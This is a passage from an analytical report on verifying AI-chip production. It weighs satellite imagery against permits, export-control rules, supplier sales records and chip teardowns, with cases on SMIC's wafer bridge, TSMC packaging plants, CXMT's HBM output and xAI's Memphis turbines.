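The model counts only dies that defects have destroyed. Other dies work but are too slow or use too much power. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) mentions rumours that China's advanced fabs lose many large dies this way. If so, counting every working die would overstate the supply of usable AI chips.

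### The SMIC wafer bridge

The same article, which SemiAnalysis published on 28 October 2024, contains the best-known attempt to infer from a satellite image what happens inside a chip plant. It describes two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed link through which an automated overhead track can move wafers. One fab was on the Entity List and working on advanced AI processors. The other officially ran only older processes and could still import many foreign machines that the first could not. Patel and colleagues argue that the two had become "effectively one fab", because a wafer could start in the restricted fab, cross the bridge for a step on an imported machine, and return.

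A sharp satellite image can support the first part of this account by showing an enclosed structure between two buildings, and a series of images would show when it appeared. Imagery would not show whether the structure contains an overhead track, because enclosed bridges between buildings also carry pipes, cables and staff. Patel and colleagues state that the link carries wafers, and their knowledge of the industry makes this credible, but they do not name the buildings or cite a source for that detail in the article's text. The buildings' legal status comes from US government records.

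Patel and colleagues infer that the two fabs share production, but they offer no direct evidence and instead ask whether readers believe that nothing crosses the bridge. They have a good argument from motive, since an automated track between two cleanrooms is expensive and SMIC would hardly have built one without intending to use it. Sharing would also be technically easy, because the upper wiring layers of a 7 nm chip are coarse enough for the machines in a 28 nm fab. But chipmakers also link fabs for ordinary reasons, such as balancing the load between two lines or sharing measuring equipment. The bridge shows that SMIC could easily have moved restricted wafers through the unrestricted fab, but establishing that it did would require the tracking records of individual wafers, which every modern fab keeps.

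SemiAnalysis sells research and data about the chip industry, and it openly argues for stricter export controls in the article. Both facts are reasons to want confirmation from someone else, though neither makes the account wrong. Tom's Hardware's *US Congressman accuses SMIC of making 7nm chips for China* later described the bridge as "revealed", but it repeated the October account and added no new evidence. It also reported that the congressman, Michael McCaul, wanted to suspend SMIC's export licences unless China allowed a thorough audit of the company's facilities and records, and such an audit could settle the matter.

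SMIC's best-known public defence predates the allegation about shared machines. TRT World's *US imposes curbs on exports to China's top chipmaker SMIC* reports that when Washington restricted SMIC's suppliers in 2020, the company said it worked only for civilian and commercial customers. Even if that statement were entirely true, it would not answer the allegation, because it is about who buys the chips.

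Patel and colleagues also describe how a company can have machines delivered to a warehouse or an unrestricted plant and truck them to a restricted one later, so two plants can share machines without a bridge between them. The article gives examples of listed and unlisted plants that are near each other but not connected, including some in Shenzhen.

On 2 December 2024, five weeks after the article appeared, the US government added eight red flags to its guidance for exporters, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). One of them, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, applies when a "bridge, tunnel, or other connection" joins a mature fab to one that makes advanced chips. Suppliers must then treat both buildings as a single advanced facility, unless the Bureau has confirmed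 in a written opinion that the connected plant's process is not advanced. For processors, the US threshold for "advanced" is 14/16 nm or better.

The timing does not prove that the article prompted the rule. Still, the rule is a sensible response to the limits of the evidence, because it attaches a legal consequence to the bridge, which outsiders can see. Officials no longer have to show that a wafer crossed it. The connection alone is enough to restrict the second building until someone produces better information about what happens there. Previously, an exporter with no other grounds for suspicion could generally accept a customer's statement that a plant ran only older processes. The rule's weakness is that a company can avoid this red flag by using trucks instead of a bridge.

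On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 organisations, including an SMIC research company in Shanghai and a chip technology center in Beijing. The Bureau said it listed these two because both had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or parts that "risk supporting" advanced production at listed companies' plants. This is close to what Patel and colleagues had alleged, but the Bureau's reason concerns different organisations and describes a risk. It is not a finding that SMIC had shared machines across a bridge.

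The government also tightened its licensing policy for SMIC. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), officials would now presume denial for all controlled items except equipment for 200 mm production, which they would consider case by case. Wafer size is a more practical dividing line than the process node. Advanced chips use only 300 mm wafers, as McGuire notes, and a machine built for 200 mm wafers generally can't handle larger ones, regardless of the node its owner reports.

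McGuire would go further and restrict all equipment for 300 mm wafers throughout China. Patel and colleagues likewise argue that regulators should treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because nobody can control how a company uses a machine once it is in the country. Both proposals would reduce the need to know what each building makes, but they would also block machines for ordinary 28 nm chips. Congress has moved in the same direction with the MATCH Act, which would cut off most remaining sales of DUV scanners to China. In December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The scanners already in Chinese fabs would stay there, and it would still be unclear which of them print 7 nm chips.

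## Packaging and memory plants

A processor die from a 7 nm line must still go to a packaging plant, where machines join it to high-bandwidth memory. That memory starts in a different kind of fab, which makes DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. A shortage at either plant limits the number of finished AI chips, however many processor dies a country can make.

### Turning dies into an AI chip

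In TSMC's CoWoS process, the dies sit on a layer of wiring called an interposer. Manufacturers deposit, pattern, etch and polish this wiring much as they would in a fab, then fill vertical holes with metal to carry signals to the underside. The wiring is far coarser than a processor's, so old lithography scanners are good enough. Production still needs a proper cleanroom, pure water and scrubbers, which makes it one of the most fab-like parts of packaging.

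Next, a machine places tested processor dies and memory stacks on the interposer, and heat melts thousands of tiny solder bumps to connect them. These bumps are large enough to tolerate more dust than a transistor can. Direct chip stacking, which TSMC calls SoIC, needs a cleaner room because the chips touch without solder. TSMC's 2024 annual report classifies SoIC as a "frontend" technology, although the stacked chips can go on to CoWoS.

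A saw then cuts the wafer into separate units, and another machine solders each one to a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads out the connections. An ordinary electronics factory could house this step. Final testing needs electricity, cooling and floor space, but hardly any gas or chemicals. The earlier tests on the parts matter because one bad part can ruin an expensive package. If a package has ten parts and each has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 90% of the packages will work.

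HBM needs its own assembly line. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, a maker must master vertical connections, stacking, cooling and testing as well as the DRAM itself. Machines make metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), in the DRAM wafers and grind the wafers thin. They then stack 8 or 12 dies on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron do most of this themselves. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity for it. A Chinese memory stack may therefore pass through several companies' buildings.

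### What the buildings look like

Packaging involves far fewer chemical steps than chip fabrication. A packaging plant may therefore need only a small waterworks, a short row of scrubbers, and a few gas tanks instead of air-separation columns, all attached to an ordinary industrial building.

Size is a less reliable clue, because the leading packaging plants are not small. TSMC's Advanced Backend Fab 6 in Zhunan has a 14.3-hectare site, according to a company press release carried by TradingView. TSMC (2023) calls it the company's first plant to automate packaging and testing under one roof. The Online Citizen's *TSMC plans new Tainan fab by 2028* (2026) gives 15.46 hectares for the planned Tainan fab, and Taiwan News gives about 17 hectares for another fab in Kaohsiung. An analyst could not tell from area alone which of these sites is the packaging plant.

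Packaging seems to need less room per wafer. TSMC designed Backend Fab 6 to handle more than a million wafers a year, the same capacity it planned for the first three phases of Fab 18, whose buildings alone cover an estimated 16 to 19 hectares. According to the press release, Backend Fab 6 also has capacity for more than 10 million hours of testing a year. That would keep about 1,140 test machines running around the clock indoors, where satellites cannot see them.

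The packaging campus in Chiayi is larger still. Taipei Times (2026) reports that its second phase would add about 89 hectares and three factories, though the plan also has room for companies in other fields. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* mentions new wastewater works and reservoirs there. An analyst searching for fabs by their water supply could mistake this campus for one.

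Packaging lines can also go into buildings on a fab campus. TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC was expected to repurpose part of its Arizona site for packaging because it could no longer wait for a separate one. The brokerage research summarised by 中财网 lists a packaging plant among the Arizona buildings under construction, though its satellite images could not confirm that use. Analysts also have more buildings to sort into fabs and packaging plants. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) counts both types in its total of 25, and says TSMC used to add five or six a year.

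Independent test houses are the hardest to recognise. Taipei Times reports that the American test company ISE Labs bought a building of 5,942 square metres in California. If that figure is its footprint, the building would cover about 59 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, compared with roughly 1,100 for one of Micron's New York fabs. Even in a sharp image, it would look much like an ordinary commercial building.

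### A display plant changes its use

A plant may be put to a new use with little change to the building, as TSMC's purchase of a display plant in Tainan shows. The Taiwanese company Innolux made liquid-crystal panels there until it closed the line at the end of 2023, according to TrendForce (2024). On 15 August 2024 TSMC agreed to buy the plant for NT$17.14 billion (about $530 million). In its stock exchange filing, TSMC said only that the plant was for future operations, and Taipei Times noted that the company would not say whether this meant CoWoS or another kind of packaging.

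Published figures for the plant's total area differ. DIGITIMES gives 317,445 square metres, while TrendForce's *TSMC Acquires Innolux's Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity* (2024) gives just over 96,000. The smaller figure is almost certainly in ping, a Taiwanese unit of about 3.3 square metres, since 96,000 ping is about 317,000 square metres. An analyst who used it as printed would have estimated less than a third of the real floor space.

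TrendForce's *TSMC's Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024), citing the China Times, said the building needed only internal modifications. TSMC expected the first equipment in April 2025 and production in the second half of that year.

No before-and-after satellite comparison of the site seems to have been published, but the reported work suggests that a 2023 image would show a large industrial building with much the same outdoor utilities as a fab. A 2025 image would probably show the same building and most of the same equipment. An emptier car park in 2024 and contractors' vehicles in 2025 would fit a conversion, but would fit a new display line equally well. An analyst who relied on outdoor utilities might have wrongly identified the plant as a chip fab in both years.

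Company information settled the question. A list of sites in a report from TSMC (2025) includes "Advanced Backend Fab 8" at an address in Tainan's Xinshi district, and "backend" is the industry's word for packaging and testing. The list does not mention Innolux, but TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025) makes the connection, reporting that TSMC opened the former Innolux plant on 2 April 2025 for two versions of CoWoS. The opening is poor evidence of production because equipment deliveries were only due to begin that month. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed an expectation of small-scale production by the end of 2025.

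Even published capacity figures for the plant need checking. The China Times report said the plant's capacity would be nine times that of Backend Fab 6. Taken literally, this would be 9 million wafers a year, or 750,000 a month. The forecast for all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 was 90,000 a month. The comparison may refer to floor space or to CoWoS alone.

TSMC also bought a display plant from HannStar, but demolished it because the layout did not suit a fab. It turned a solar-cell plant it had bought into an automated warehouse. Satellite images would show the demolition clearly, but might show almost nothing of the warehouse conversion. Focus Taiwan reported that Micron was also expected to buy two display plants in Tainan for packaging and testing, so the Innolux conversion may become less unusual.

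Conversions can also leave fewer documents. Supply-chain sources told the China Times that TSMC chose the Innolux plant mainly to avoid a slow environmental review. Such reviews can reveal a plant's purpose early. Officials in Miaoli County, where Zhunan is, approved one for a TSMC plant, and Focus Taiwan described the plant as a packaging and testing facility while it was still only planned.

### CXMT's memory fabs and its HBM

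DRAM fabs, such as the ones Micron plans in New York, are as easy to see as processor fabs. An anonymous forum user (gelgoog, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*) picked out the individual fab buildings of CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, in a free Sentinel-2 image of Hefei.

Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists two CXMT fabs in Hefei and one in Beijing, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month. More are under construction in Hefei and Shanghai. Satellite images can show that expansion but not how many of the wafers will become HBM, and published estimates of that number vary widely.

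Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that HBM took about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 2%. They expect it to take about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. The Korean newspaper MK, according to Wccftech, reported a plan to give HBM 20% of production, or about 60,000 wafers. Wang and colleagues' estimate is better documented because they compare it with CXMT's stock-market filings, in which ordinary memory brings in about 99% of revenue. The filings support the 2025 figure but are much weaker evidence for the 2026 forecast.

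The yield is also uncertain. Two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at 20% to 30%, against around 70% at SK Hynix (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). CXMT did not comment.

If an HBM die measures 110 square millimetres, about 580 fit on a wafer by the earlier formula. With eight dies in a stack and eight stacks on a processor, one wafer holds enough memory for nine processors before losses.

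| Wafers for HBM each month | Processors supplied at 20% yield | At 30% yield | At 70% yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 9,000 | 13,500 | 31,500 |
| 30,000 | 54,000 | 81,000 | 189,000 |
| 60,000 | 108,000 | 162,000 | 378,000 |

CXMT's fabs could look the same from orbit in all nine cases. The company could also supply more processors without using more wafers by putting fewer dies in each stack. Going from 12 dies to 8 gives 50% more stacks from the same number of good dies, though each stack holds less data. According to Tom's Hardware, SK Hynix described lower stacks as a way to make more stacks with the same capacity.

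A stacking line is easier to hide than a fab. Wang and colleagues describe two packaging and testing companies separated from CXMT's Hefei fab by only a street or a wall, one of which gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. A satellite image would show that the companies are next to the fab, but not whether either stacks HBM. Since early 2024, the chipmaker XMC has been building an HBM line in Wuhan designed for 3,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production.

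A larger stacking plant in Shanghai became known through documents on a local government website. Taipei Times reported in 2024 that CXMT's parent company would invest at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) in the plant, which would do TSV packaging and have a capacity of 30,000 units a month. The units are probably wafers, because 30,000 finished stacks would supply only 3,750 processors a month, which is very little for that price. Production was due to start in mid-2026 according to the documents, but Tom's Hardware now gives the end of 2026. Satellite images could help check whether the building is ready, but they could not have shown that the plant would use TSVs.

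Press reports about HBM can also be wrong. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a DigiTimes report that CXMT had begun mass production. More than two years later, Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Satellite images of the Hefei fab could not have revealed the mistake, because the fab was running whether or not it made HBM.

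| Plant | What is visible outside | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor fab | Tall building, large gas and water supply, many scrubbers | Process node, yield, share of wafers for AI |
| DRAM fab | Much the same | Share of wafers that become HBM |
| Packaging plant | Large industrial building, usually lighter utilities | Type of packaging, output, whose chips |
| Test house | Ordinary building with extra power and cooling | Nearly everything about the chips |

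### When packaging or memory sets the limit

A factory cannot finish an AI chip without all its parts, so the scarcest one determines the total:

   AI chips per month = the smallest of (processor dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

Only working dies and stacks count, and packaging losses reduce the result further.

The hypothetical plant described earlier, which secretly runs a 7 nm process, made between 38,400 and 448,000 good AI dies a month across nine combinations of yield and AI share. If each processor needs one die and the country has enough HBM for only 81,000 processors, the total is 81,000 in seven of the nine combinations. A better estimate of the memory supply would therefore change the verifier's total directly, while a better estimate of the fab's yield usually would not.

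Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argue that Huawei was heading for this situation. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million. If they were right, an estimate based on even a perfect count of processor wafers would have been at least 16 times Huawei's actual output. They assumed no smuggling and want tighter export controls on memory, but the gap is large enough that sizeable errors in the forecast would not close it.

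Stockpiles make it even harder to infer production from factories. By the same account, China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of US restrictions and their enforcement. At 110 square millimetres each, all 13 million would cover about 1,430 square metres in a single layer, so they would fit easily in an ordinary warehouse. A packaging plant could draw on them for months even if the country's memory fabs made no HBM.

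The limiting stage can also change. Taipei Times (2024) reported that a shortage of CoWoS capacity was holding back AI chip shipments. TSMC hoped to balance supply and demand by 2026, but in January 2026 Chen and Chen still called advanced packaging the tightest bottleneck worldwide (*TSMC reshapes advanced packaging expansion, shifting AP8, AP7, and US fab plans*). Chang and Chao report that TSMC expects its CoWoS and SoIC capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. Memory or processor dies could then become the tighter limit for its customers, so a verifier needs current figures for packaging, memory and processor dies.

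*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accordingly proposes monitoring HBM production, packaging and testing as well as processor fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because TSMC dominates CoWoS and only three companies produce HBM. CXMT would be a fourth, and the Chinese packaging companies add more sites to monitor. But inspectors inside a packaging plant would have a fairly simple task. If they counted 800,000 HBM stacks arriving in a month, and each AI chip needed eight, the plant could make at most 100,000 chips from them.

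## Combining images with filings, permits and equipment-supplier evidence

Most verifiers will not have an inspector inside a packaging plant to count memory stacks as they arrive, so they have to rely on images and on records made for other purposes. An air-permit application, for example, may list equipment that the company's press office would leave out, because the engineer filling it in is probably thinking about emission limits rather than export controls.

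### What each record can prove

| Record | Who produces it | What it can establish | Why it may be wrong or missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental review | An agency or consultants, using the company's data | Building areas, planned utilities, schedule | Describes a plan, often without the confidential parts |
| Air permit | A regulator, from the company's application | Number and size of emitting units, legal limits | May lag behind changes or omit temporary equipment |
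| Grid filing | A utility | Power requested and connection date | Requests can exceed use, and on-site generators may be absent |
| Water filing | A utility or state agency | Planned flows, treatment, applicant's name | Plants in industrial parks may share the works |
| Company accounts | The company, with auditors | Revenue, spending, sometimes capacity | Totals combine several plants, and private firms publish little |
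| Listing prospectus | The company and its bankers | Shareholders, main customers, capacity | Its purpose is to sell shares, and it may disguise sensitive names |
| Tender | The buyer | Type of machine, sometimes the winning supplier | Companies can also buy privately or through an agent |
| Job advertisement | The employer or a recruiter | Skills and machines the company wants | The job may be in research or on a future line |
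| Customs data | Customs officials, from importers' declarations | Value and origin of imported machines | One code covers many machines, and the importer may not be the user |
| Sales and service records | Equipment makers | Model, buyer, delivery address, repairs | Mostly confidential, and machines can move after delivery |
| Teardown | A laboratory | Process, and often the manufacturer | Covers a few chips and says nothing about volume |

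Many of these records rely on information from the company. Regulators usually copy an air permit's equipment list from the company's application, so the two documents count as one source for what the company planned. An inspector's visit or a meter reading would be a separate source.

Chinese authorities also publish environmental reviews of factories, often with lists of machines and yearly quantities of materials. Such a list can be more useful for estimating output than an American review that mainly describes buildings and emissions. But companies can withhold trade secrets, and a sensitive project may never appear online. The documents that revealed CXMT's planned stacking plant in Shanghai were on a local government website. A verifier who finds similar documents should save a dated copy, because the page may disappear.

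One site can appear under several names. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) lists CTC Property LLC as the applicant for the Colossus Water Recycling Plant in Memphis. The Memphis Flyer identifies that company as xAI's real estate affiliate. In a statement to the TV station WREG, xAI called the data center site the "Electrolux facility", while the local utility used the name of the road. In Mississippi, a dispute over xAI's turbines involves another subsidiary, MZX Tech. A search for only "xAI" could miss much of this, so it's better to search by address and land parcel too. The same applies to a Chinese fab, where a local subsidiary with an unfamiliar name may have filed the documents.

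Each office also records only what it is responsible for. When the NAACP, a US civil rights group, complained about the Memphis turbines, the utility said it had no authority over turbine permits and had to serve any customer in its territory, according to the Tri-State Defender. Its records therefore cover the site's grid power but not the turbines.

### Matching a fab's permit to an image

Micron's environmental review and air-permit application for its New York fabs, described earlier, show how this works for a chip plant.

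| Declared for each fab | What an image can check | What it cannot check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main building, 111,000 sq m and 45 m tall | Area and height | The cleanroom, about half the footprint |
| Gas yard with 52 m columns | Number and height of columns | Which gases flow, and how much |
| Acid and ammonia scrubbers, thermal oxidizers | Units and stacks outside enclosures | Which chemicals each unit treats |
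| Heating equipment and emergency generators indoors | Perhaps stacks and air intakes | Number and size of machines |
| Substation, 16,000 sq m | Transformers, if outdoors | The load they carry |

The building's area is the best test. For a building measuring 250 m by 444 m, a 1 m error on each side would change the measured area by only about 0.6%. If the finished building were 10% larger than the declared one, the difference would be too large to be measurement error, and the company should be able to explain it.

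Once the building's area in the image matches the area given in the review, the analyst can have more confidence in the review's figure for the cleanroom, which the image can't show. This is still an inference, because a company could report the outside of a building correctly and change the inside.

Scrubbers and generators are harder to match. Fewer units than the permit allows may only mean that the company is building in phases or has put some behind noise screens, as Micron intends to do. More units than the permit allows would be more serious, since a permit normally sets an upper limit. Before making an accusation, the analyst has to rule out spare units and ordinary ventilation equipment, and check that the permit is the version in force on the day of the image, which mattered a lot in Memphis.

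### The turbines at Colossus

The best-known use of overhead images to check a data center's compliance with a permit involved xAI's gas turbines in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and that 35 were visible by April 2025 and 12 in October. It concludes that xAI had clearly exceeded its permit limit and then complied.

The two counts seem sound, but the legal history is wrong. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported in 2024 that, according to the Shelby County Health Department, the turbines had no air permit and temporary ones did not need one. The county issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines on 2 July 2025, so the limit of 15 did not exist when the aerial photographs were taken in April 2025.

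The photographs came from a flight arranged for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines. The group's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* says that xAI was running 35 turbines, more than it had applied for, "without any permit at all". Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* used the same photographs but described 15 turbines as already permitted. The figure of 15 probably came from xAI's application, and the mistake is easy to miss because 15 turbines were later permitted.

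Because of this mistake, comparing 35 turbines with 15 could not settle the dispute. If the county was right that temporary turbines needed no permit, having more than 15 was not in itself a violation, and if the law center was right, all 35 were unlawful. The count still mattered to the law center's case, because the center argued that a group of turbines with such large emissions needed a stricter type of permit.

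Federal records strongly support the law center's position. The NAACP, which appealed against the July permit, says the county had relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that usually covers equipment like construction machinery. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it has historically regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources rather than nonroad engines. The definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to the federal performance standards for turbines. This makes the county's exemption hard to defend, though the EPA has left open the option of moving portable turbines into the nonroad category later.

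Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025) reports that the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot on 15 December 2025, after a seven-hour meeting. A dismissal for mootness means that the board saw nothing left to decide, so it did not settle whether the earlier turbines were legal.

A federal judge later considered a similar argument about the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that on 30 October 2026 the judge rejected the claim that they were exempt as mobile sources and let the NAACP's lawsuit continue. The ruling makes the exemption look weaker in general, but it came before any trial and does not cover the Memphis turbines.

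The October 2025 image shows 12 turbines, which is within the 15 allowed by the July permit. It is also consistent with xAI's statement to WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only the permitted ones. The image is weaker evidence that only permitted turbines were running, because an optical image cannot show which turbines are running and may not be sharp enough to match each one to the model in the permit.

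Images may become more useful under the EPA's new rule, which sets lighter requirements for small and medium turbines that stay at one location for up to 24 months. Operators mainly have to keep the paperwork on site, where outsiders can't read it. Two images taken more than 24 months apart could show turbines in the same place, but not whether the operator had swapped one for another. A swap does not extend the 24 months under the rule, so an inspector would need serial numbers and operating dates to test compliance.

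### What equipment makers' sales reveal

For chip plants, equipment makers' records are probably the most valuable documents, because the accounts of just five companies cover most of the world's chipmaking machines. McGuire puts the combined market share of Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, ASML and Tokyo Electron at 80% to 85%, citing *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

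Equipment purchases are also too large to hide easily. McGuire says that equipment represents 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. At that share, a 2 nm plant costing $25 billion to $35 billion would need $17.5 billion to $28 billion of machines. A plant using an older process costs less, but a large new one should still noticeably increase its suppliers' sales.

The committee found that the five companies sold about $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of their combined sales. This is good evidence that Chinese chipmakers kept buying heavily after the United States tightened its controls. Most of the trade was legal, since the controls covered only certain machines and customers. The total does not show that the buyers were making advanced chips, because they may have been expanding 28 nm production or stocking up in case the rules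 tightened again. It can also include machines for foreign-owned fabs in China.

Sales figures for each customer would be much more informative, but they are rarely public. They can also mislead, because American and allied companies have faced different rules. The United States bars its companies from sending any tools to advanced Chinese fabs. McGuire says its allies restrict only certain tools, so SMIC South, which he calls China's most advanced fab, continued to receive allied equipment after losing access to American technology. An analyst with only the American companies' records might see sales fall to zero and wrongly conclude that the fab had stopped expanding.

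Service records could help show whether a machine is in use. McGuire says that staff from allied equipment makers still work on site at SMIC and Huawei plants, and that China probably could not keep its deep-ultraviolet scanners running without ASML's help. If he is right, regular repairs to a scanner would be strong evidence that it was working, which no satellite image can establish. But his testimony contains no service logs, and he wants governments to ban this work. American companies ended on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs, so the lack of an American service record is weak evidence that a machine is idle.

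Evidence from foreign suppliers also misses equipment made in China. Chinese makers supplied 14% of their home market in 2023, more than double their share in 2020, so an estimate based only on foreign suppliers would have missed about one-seventh of the equipment. That omission was tolerable for advanced plants at the time because, according to McGuire, a fab with only Chinese machines could probably manage no better than 90 nm. It will matter more as Chinese machines improve.

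Even a complete delivery list cannot establish what a plant does with its scanners. Suppose one deep-ultraviolet scanner can make 150,000 exposures a month. Using the earlier figures of 40 exposures for a 28 nm wafer and 80 for a 7 nm wafer, the hypothetical plant would need only six scanners to make its declared 20,000 wafers a month at 28 nm. If ASML's records show 12, the plant could make 1.8 million exposures a month, enough for 45,000 wafers at 28 nm or 22,500 at 7 nm.

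### What a teardown settles

An analyst can find out what a plant's machines produce by examining a finished chip. Engineers open the package, photograph the die and cut through it, then measure the transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. They compare the results with chips from known manufacturers. TechInsights' *Compliance and Supply Chain Monitor* advertises this service, including identification of a chip's fab source and country of origin, to companies worried about export controls. This is a sales claim, and it matters less than the level of confidence in each identification.

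In December 2025 the company concluded that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, with a process called N+3. This process is denser than SMIC's earlier 7 nm process but still much less dense than the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. Even years of satellite images of SMIC's plants could not have established this, because the difference lies in the spacing of lines a few tens of nanometres apart.

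The teardown established that SMIC could make such a chip and that some had reached customers, but it did not reveal the yield, the number of wafers or which SMIC building the chips came from.

Teardowns also arrive late. SMIC's 7 nm cryptocurrency chip had been in production for about a year when TechInsights identified it. A chip that goes straight into a government data center may never reach a laboratory, so the lack of a teardown is poor evidence that a process does not exist. The brand on the package does not reliably identify the manufacturer, since Huawei designs chips that other companies make.

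### Weighing the sources

The hypothetical 28 nm plant shows how to combine these sources. Suppose images from its construction suggest 40,000 square metres of cleanroom, and supplier records show 12 scanners. The environmental review contains the declared figure of 20,000 wafers a month. The company has also advertised for engineers with experience of multiple patterning, which a 28 nm plant barely needs.

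The verifier should first list the possible explanations, including innocent ones, and write down what each source would show under each one. Doing this before buying more images or records makes it harder to fit new evidence to a favourite theory.

| Evidence | 28 nm plant with room to expand | 28 nm plant making 40,000 wafers | 7 nm line making 20,000 wafers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 sq m of cleanroom | Plausible | Expected | Plausible |
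| 12 scanners | Possible if the company bought early | Expected | Expected |
| Review gives 20,000 wafers | Expected | The company understated output | Expected |
| Advertisement for patterning engineers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
| Purchases of blank wafers | About 20,000 a month | About 40,000 a month | About 20,000 a month |
| Teardown of a chip traced to the plant | 28 nm | 28 nm | 7 nm, if the sample is from that line |

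The floor area and the scanners do little to separate the two dishonest explanations, high output and a 7 nm line, and another sharp image would probably add nothing. Wafer purchase records would distinguish high output from the other two cases, and a teardown of the chips could reveal a 7 nm line. The job advertisement suggests 7 nm, but the company might want the engineers for a research team elsewhere, so the advertisement is a reason to look for better evidence.

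The verifier should trace every source back to whoever first made the observation. In the Memphis case, several accounts of the 35 turbines go back to one flight, so they are good evidence that the photographs exist but not independent counts. News about chip plants has the same problem. For example, TrendForce's account of the 7 nm line at Hua Hong relied on the Reuters report.

Counting a repeated report as separate evidence can change the conclusion. Suppose a verifier estimates a 10% chance that a secret 7 nm line exists, and a press report is four times as likely to appear if the line exists as if it does not. The report raises the chance to about 31%. If a second outlet repeats the story and the verifier treats it as new evidence of the same strength, the chance rises to 64%, even though the repeat adds no information.

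Missing evidence counts against an explanation only if the source would normally have recorded the thing that is missing. For example, if a new fab depends on imports, its scanners should appear in a full customs record, but there may be no tender because the company may have bought its machines privately.

The verifier can then judge each part of the claim separately. With the evidence above, and assuming that company and land records agree on who runs the plant, the result might be:

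| Claim | Confidence that it is true | Main reason | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plant exists | Very high | Images from independent suppliers | Almost nothing |
| The declared company operates it | High | Permit, land and company records | A hidden owner, or a contract to run a line for someone else |
| It makes only 28 nm chips | Low | The excess scanners and the advertisement leave other explanations open | Process records, or a teardown traced to the plant |
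| It starts 20,000 wafers a month | Low | The figure comes from the company | Purchases of blank wafers, or an inspector's count |

Low confidence in the last two claims means that the evidence cannot yet rule out the alternatives, not that the company lied. The output estimate also depends on the node, so the verifier should give both limits, 45,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and 22,500 at 7 nm, and state the node assumed for each.

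## Case study: Huawei-linked plants in Shenzhen

Analysts have good pictures of a group of new plants in Shenzhen that they link to Huawei, but hardly any documents about the plants. Huawei designs Ascend, China's leading line of AI processors. The United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019, so it has a motive to obtain chipmaking machines under other names.

The accusation against Huawei predates the best-known pictures of the plants. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, told Bloomberg that Huawei had acquired at least two chip plants and was building three more (Clarke, *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network*). The association estimated that the Chinese government had given Huawei about $30 billion for the effort. Clarke names three companies in Shenzhen: PXW, run by a former Huawei executive; SwaySure, a memory start-up; and PengXinXu,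 which later became Pensun.

### Three sites in Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times published Planet Labs images from 2022 and April 2025 of Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters. According to a caption in heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the later image shows three new chip plants. The opening paragraphs of the Financial Times article, quoted in OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*, describe factories in "the same distinctive style" that developed rapidly after construction started in 2022.

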